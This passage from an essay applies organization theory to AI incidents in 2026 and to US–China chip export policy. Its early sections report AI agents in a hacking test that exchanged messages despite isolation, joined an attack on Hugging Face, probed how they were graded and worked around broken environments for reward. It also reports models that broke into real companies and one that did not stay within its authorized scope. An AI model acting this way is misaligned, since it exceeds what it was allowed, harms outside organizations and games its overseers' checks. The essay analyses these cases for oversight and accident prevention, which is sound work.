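OpenAI is under investigation, so it has reason to prefer a story in which its leaders missed the warnings to one in which they understood them and carried on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had just sent the company a subpoena. Krasner's suspicion about political leaders may therefore apply here too. Hugging Face and the developer of the software store can check parts of the chronology against their own records, but they cannot check what OpenAI's leaders understood.

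### Agents as neither employees nor equipment

Organization theory was written for people and accident theory mostly for machines operated by people, so neither was written for agents like those in the July incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied these agents on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Others passed its assignments on, and some ran experiments that could spoil their own results but would inform the rest.

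Unlike ordinary equipment, employees share what they learn, but a company can question them afterward, and they differ from one another in ways that matter for safety. A Minuteman launch needs two officers partly because two people seldom fail in the same way at the same moment. Two copies of one model may well do so, as Scharre feared for weapons. Still, the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched did not all behave alike, since most never used the message board. A reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* points to one agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part in the attack, which went ahead anyway.

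Training shapes agents somewhat as rewards shape staff. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, agents increasingly tried to get around their environment when a tool was missing or broken, and they sometimes earned a reward for it. The hacking test then gave them more occasions to try such workarounds. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

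Ding's approach is most useful here. The faulty tasks and the misplaced rewards both date from before the agents reached the outside world, and better supervision in July would not have removed either. Unlike the Army and its contractor, though, OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the model, but this did not guarantee that information passed between the two roles.

### Anthropic's review of its old tests

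OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were the attackers. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It found signs that a model might have reached the internet and suspended all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic told the affected organizations and its testing partner on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It told the public on 30 July.

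The cause was human error in setting up the test environments, and the models had treated the real systems they entered as part of a simulation. NORAD's staff had the reverse problem in November 1979, when a simulated attack looked real. In both cases, safety depended on a separation between the exercise and real systems that the participants could not see.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other laboratories to do similar reviews. High reliability theorists recommend this kind of learning from other organizations' failures. The report also shows that evidence of the April break-in was in Anthropic's files for about three months before a search found it in a day or two. The company kept excellent records but had no routine for reading them. Model II explains the delay more easily than Model I, since a company that had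 accepted the risk would have had little reason to start searching after a rival's embarrassment. A Model I analyst could still reply that the embarrassment changed the calculation, because an outsider might now find the break-ins first.

Unlike Sagan's archives, the review also includes a count of uneventful cases. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports more than 141,000 test runs, or about one break-in per 47,000 runs. We should not treat this as an accident rate for AI agents, because many of the runs may have offered no route to the internet and Anthropic was searching for only one kind of failure.

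The length of the delay between an incident and its disclosure doesn't reveal the cause. On 18 June an AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September. The developer may have noticed at once and delayed the report because its officials disagreed or because it was weighing the publicity, or its monitoring may have failed to detect the incident until September.

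### One contractor for several companies

Axios reported that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. Meta and Google both ran tests with the same contractor, a security company called Irregular. If one fault in a contractor's environment can release several companies' models, the companies' separate safety teams provide much less protection than they seem to. An analyst who counted each company's incident separately would also count one cause several times.

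Suppose that four companies each build their own test environment and each has a 5% chance of a serious mistake. The chance that at least one company has a leak is about 19%, and the chance that all four do is one in 160,000. If all four use one contractor with the same 5% chance of a mistake, the chance of either outcome is 5%. Sharing a contractor therefore makes a leak less likely but much worse, because it affects all four companies. A specialist may also make fewer mistakes than a company that does this work only occasionally, so companies would not necessarily be safer on their own.

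Incidents that involve the same contractor do not necessarily result from the same fault. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that OpenAI described other incidents, involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. That rules out a single chain of events, but the incidents could still share an underlying weakness. Finding out would require comparing the test configurations, and no single company has all of them.

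### The OpenAI board in November 2023

The accounts of the 2026 incidents contain almost no disagreement among officials. This is only weak evidence against Model III, because a company's technical report on its own incident is unlikely to include such disagreement. The best-known dispute inside an AI company predates these incidents and involved no accident.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, a nonprofit body with legal control of the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had supported the dismissal. Within five days the company had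 agreed to take Altman back, and most of the board had to leave.

Model I does not easily explain why a company would dismiss and reinstate the same person in under a week. Attributing the reversal to a miscalculation by OpenAI leaves open who miscalculated. Model III offers a simpler explanation. The board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft controlled what the company needed to keep operating. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a high price. Allison's saying that where people stand depends on where they sit predicts the behavior of Microsoft and of most employees. It does not predict Sutskever's, because he changed sides while holding the same positions in the company.

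A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to worries about product safety, although many observers had seen the crisis as a contest between caution and speed. Helen Toner, one of the board members who left, later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. As with the ExCom, most of the testimony comes from participants with reputations to protect. The sequence of events is clear enough to show that OpenAI was not a single player, but it does not show what would happen if its safety staff and sales staff disagreed about a release. If the board had promised a government on 16 November that OpenAI would show restraint, the people who made that promise would have lost control of the company within a week.

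### Stopping work after an incident

High reliability theorists could point to much evidence from the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped training the main model involved in the attack and delayed the release of its next public model, GPT-6 Astra, which began in early September. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records a temporary halt in training at Anthropic, stronger security and a reorganization. Anthropic moved engineers to security work. These measures were expensive, and no company would have taken them under the harshest version of the race model, in which the slightest caution loses the race.

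Most of them came after public embarrassment, however, when a purely self-interested company would also have stopped to protect its reputation. A company's decisions before a public failure are more informative. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The decision is better evidence for high reliability theory than the halt in July, though by then regulators and reporters were also watching OpenAI closely.

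Under OpenAI's most interesting new rule, teams that receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test went on because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The fail-safe procedure that Wohlstetter favored for bombers reversed a default in much the same way.

Such a rule is more practical for an AI company than for a nuclear command, because mistakenly pausing a test wastes some computing time, whereas mistakenly launching missiles starts a war. If an escaped agent would do 500 times as much harm as a needless pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape is above 0.2%, so hundreds of false alarms for each real one would be tolerable. But tired staff might stop obeying the rule after two hundred false alarms. OpenAI is also working on a system that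 would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alarm, which would help when staff are absent but not when they dismiss the alarm.

OpenAI also plans to spell out who may pause a test, isolate a system or notify an outside organization. Bouchard found that Kennedy and McNamara had left similar questions open during the blockade. The company estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be right, but the monitoring's designers already knew how the incident had unfolded.

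### Who investigates

Companies wrote most of this record themselves. The main exception is the inquiry by METR and Redwood, but its scope excluded the questions that matter most to organization theory. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident, what it planned to change, or the earlier events in training. The account of who saw which warning, and how they responded, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

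The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, and they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their findings. Maas had expected companies to withhold information about incidents, and here the investigators were also under some pressure, because they wanted companies to keep sharing it.

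OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to cheat with. After their limited inquiry, Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. A company that accepted OpenAI's explanation would hide the answers better, while one that accepted the investigators' explanation would also look at what its models believe about how it grades them.

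METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, to determine whether particular training runs produced the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Another comment on LessWrong asks that investigators have the same access and editorial independence as American transport accident investigators, by law if companies will not grant it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators present before an incident could record the alarms that staff handled well, which companies have little reason to publish. They could also see who argued for stopping a test and who overruled them, if their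 access covers meetings as well as models.

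## Government AI policy as the work of many agencies

Governments seldom explain in detail how they reached a decision, so outsiders usually have to guess what each agency did. US policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China is a partial exception. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after news of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. Congress then released licensing records and summaries of testimony that would normally have stayed secret.

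Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to develop AI. Until late 2025, US export controls kept Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip two generations older than its newest line, out of China. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. On 14 July, seven months after Trump's announcement, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

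### The strategic explanation

Under Model I, the United States wanted to profit from Chinese demand and keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology without giving up its lead. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling advanced chips to China discourages Chinese chipmakers from trying harder to catch up, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Nvidia δεν έχει πωλήσει ακόμα τα τσιπ N200 στην Κίνα*. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule fits this aim. It kept Nvidia's newest chips off limits and capped China's H200 imports at half the number bought by American customers, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

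Huang makes much the same argument as Sacks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, but he opposes chip sales to China because he thinks they would help China's chip industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes both positions. Allison's complaint about Model I applies here, because Amodei's argument would have explained keeping the ban as well as Huang's explains lifting it.

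By the same reasoning, if American officials hoped to make China dependent on American chips, Chinese leaders had good reason to limit purchases. Graylin notes that the Chinese government pushed some leading AI labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products. On this view, exports were minimal because Washington offered chips that Beijing did not want its companies to rely on.

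Chinese companies, however, had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to a Reuters report relayed by Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. That would come to about $54 billion. An analyst who treats China as one buyer has to say that it both wanted and refused the chips. Beijing's reluctance also cannot explain why American licenses took so long.

### Licenses, lists and customs

After Trump's announcement, the Commerce Department still had to replace its presumption of denial with case-by-case review and then judge each application before anyone could ship a chip. The State, Defense and Energy departments also approve the final conditions, according to a Commerce statement in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Nvidia says review and licensing took more than half a year.

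The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. He would have had little reason to do this if the government as a whole had wanted a delay.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration settled on a tariff to collect the government's 25% share. The January rule requires an independent test in the United States, which the Commerce Department described as a check on performance and security, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The test also brings chips made in Taiwan through American customs, where officials can charge the tariff before the chips go on to China. It therefore probably served both purposes, though this is an inference from how the rule and the tariff work together.

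Different offices also kept different lists. The Pentagon's list names companies with ties to the Chinese military. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Tencent had been on it since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew them soon afterward and listed them again in June. While those three were off the list, the Commerce Department could license sales to them without contradicting it.

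The most quoted criticism of the licenses came from Chris McGuire, a former official, who called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for Chinese military companies, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports. That figure counts all four companies, but only Tencent was on the list when officials approved its licenses, and its 150,000 chips were about 17% of the total. The Pentagon's reversal in February could have been a routine correction or a concession, and the published record does not show which.

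The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its American rival AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips in total, and that the Commerce Department approved just over 879,000, about a quarter. As of May, the records marked approved orders from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

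Business Today reports that China first allowed purchases in the quarter that ended in July. H200 sales to China then reached $2.4 billion in the three months to October. At $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips, or a tenth of what the United States had approved for both companies. American licensing therefore seems to explain much of the delay until the spring, while the need for Chinese permission seems to explain much of the shortfall afterward.

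### Bargaining over the terms

Model III better explains the government's demand for a quarter of the revenue, which security officials worried about Chinese military power had no obvious reason to make. According to Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that Trump personally negotiated the share with Huang (The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*). This is one party's account of a closed-door interview, but Nvidia and AMD had already agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15% of revenue from other chip sales to China.

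Nvidia also bargained over the conditions. According to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker, officials wanted sellers to know who the buyers' cloud customers were and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. On a call in January with more than a dozen officials, Teter described a meeting with Trump and said, "He wants this to go fast." Teter called the cloud requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia tried to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. If the report is right, Nvidia wanted the process to move quickly but may have slowed it by contesting the terms.

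*Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), published by the committee's Republican majority, reports that Kessler sent Nvidia draft security conditions and that Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, which edited them. At Kessler's request, Teter then presented the Chinese companies' position to several US agencies. The Commerce Department replied that it has long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, and that the final ones protected national security. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits, so the testimony is good evidence that the buyers had access to the drafting process but doesn't show that they influenced the final conditions.

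Opposition in Congress did not stop the licensing of AI chip sales to China. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licenses for such exports (Roll Call (2026)). *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* reported that Sacks had reposted a claim that the bill was a plot against Trump's authority. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that many Republicans were uneasy about the sales in private but supported the president in public. Krasner could fairly cite this as evidence for his view that the president makes the decisions that matter most, and that the bargaining was mostly about details.

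### Records that could decide between the explanations

Routines seem to be the main reason for the delay, and bargaining is the most likely source of the 25% share. Strategy best explains why the United States held back its newest chips and why Beijing restricted purchases. These judgments rest on incomplete evidence, and three kinds of records could change them.

| Record | If strategy mattered most | If routines mattered most | If bargaining mattered most |
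|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of American approvals | They cluster around talks with China | They follow the order of applications | They follow calls from Nvidia or the White House |
| Drafts of the license conditions | Changes follow new estimates of the risk | Most wording comes from earlier licenses | Changes match the companies' requests |
| Chinese purchase permits | They increase when domestic chips run short | Waiting times depend on the agency | Companies with powerful allies get more |

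Meeks accuses Trump of using export controls as a "bargaining chip" with China, so the dates of license approvals would be especially useful. If approvals clustered just before Trump's visit to China in May, slow licensing might have been deliberate pressure. Congress probably has enough records to check this, but no comparable Chinese records are public.

### Divisions in Washington

The chip sales also caused an open quarrel between departments. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had described the two camps in 2025 as one that favored tariffs and a hard line on China and one that wanted to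 sell American AI around the world.

Other divisions concerned the AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The next day an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that the agency was investigating some of the same companies. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

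These events are weaker evidence of division than they seem. A government can encourage companies to police themselves while one of its agencies checks whether they broke the law, and the FTC had reportedly begun its inquiry weeks before the accord. A new coordinating body could reduce the confusion or add to it. Trump's dispute with Congress is clearer evidence. When Huang testified in December before a Senate committee with a Republican chairman, Trump criticized several of the senators who questioned Huang and wrote that the inquiry should end if it found nothing.

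A US president who promises another government uniform rules for American AI companies cannot deliver them alone, because states can pass their own laws. California and New York have passed safety laws for developers of the most advanced AI, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The administration and the leading companies wanted a single federal standard, but in May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also supported an Illinois bill similar to those state laws, hoping that matching state laws would create a national standard in practice (Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*).

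The AI Now Institute argues that companies have used the idea of a race between the United States and China to resist privacy and antitrust laws. If so, treating each country as a single player, which theorists do to simplify, also helps companies lobby against such laws.

### How Chinese agencies make AI rules

Specialists on China have long doubted that its government acts as a single unit. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy projects, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that authority below the top leaders was so divided that ministries and provinces had to bargain for one another's cooperation. Scholars call this pattern "fragmented authoritarianism".

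In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes how scholars, companies and several ministries help shape rules before top leaders approve the general direction. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose main job is controlling online information, has led much of this work. Companies have some influence even on vocabulary. Sheehan traces "deep synthesis", the neutral term Chinese regulators use for deepfakes, to the technology company Tencent.

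China's rules for generative AI changed a great deal between April and July 2023. The April draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would have made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data and given them three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. Six other bodies, including the science and industry ministries and the state planning commission, joined the CAC in issuing the final version in July. It required "effective measures" to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted systems that developers do not offer to the public.

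This is what we would expect if agencies that promote industry had bargained with one that controls information. But a united government could also have changed its mind after reading the public comments. There are few records of the meetings, so the two explanations are harder to tell apart than in the American case.

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang puts more emphasis on hierarchy. She argues that Chinese regulators follow signals from top leaders and often overreact, so policy toward technology companies swings between leniency and harsh enforcement. Officials in such a system may do either more or less than their leaders wanted.

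Several agencies dealt with Nvidia before the H200 decision. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the company over alleged security risks in an earlier chip, and in September the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antimonopoly law. An American official could interpret these actions as a coordinated campaign or as two agencies separately using their own powers. Chinese companies' interests also differed from the government's. Alibaba alone sought about 950,000 American chips in 2026, while the government was trying to build up domestic suppliers.

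### Promises and accidents

None of these sources covers an agreement to limit AI, so any lesson for such agreements is an inference. In the spring of 2026, Chinese officials who treated the United States as a single actor could easily have concluded that Trump's offer was insincere. The same delay would look much worse under an agreement to dismantle or inspect something by a fixed date.

Conversely, sales may continue after an official prohibits them. Teter testified that he ordered Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, but that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that build its chips into equipment and sell it in Southeast Asia. Nvidia has said that it stopped these sales in June. Malaysian trade records reported by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer processors in November 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and imports to Malaysia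 do not prove that chips reached China. But a government that had promised to keep the chips from Megaspeed would have depended on Nvidia to tell the manufacturers about the order.

An AI accident would leave less time to sort out such confusion. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese electricity network during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. US officials might honestly deny any involvement before the company knew its agents were responsible. When the US officials corrected themselves, Chinese officials could take the denial for a lie. A Chinese company's agents could put Beijing in the same position. Khrushchev faced a similar problem when a lost U-2 entered Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis.

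Officials who assume that every intrusion is deliberate will be wrong more often as accidental intrusions become more common. They will be wrong one time in ten if governments order nine intrusions for every accidental one, and half the time if accidents become as common as ordered intrusions. No government appears to have publicly mistaken an AI accident for policy so far, so this danger is plausible but not an established pattern.

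A government could also order an attack and blame it on a company's runaway agents, and a rival that had learned to expect accidents might believe the claim. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel will help more if the officials who answer can quickly get records from the company involved, and if both sides treat the first explanation as provisional.

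### When leaders take control

Central direction can be strong when leaders care enough. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The share sale would have been the largest in history, and Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just publicly criticized the regulators. In the United States, the administration moved to block Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia's latest chips within about a week of Huang's resignation.

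Both governments were stopping something, which is usually easier than getting many organizations to act. Nvidia also halted its H200 shipments to China that week, including those the American government had already approved. The sales had taken more than half a year to begin because they needed the consent of several American agencies, the Chinese government and the company, any one of which could end the sales in days. An agreement on AI should therefore be easier to keep if the dangerous activity needs permission from many organizations than if each organization has to be told to stop.
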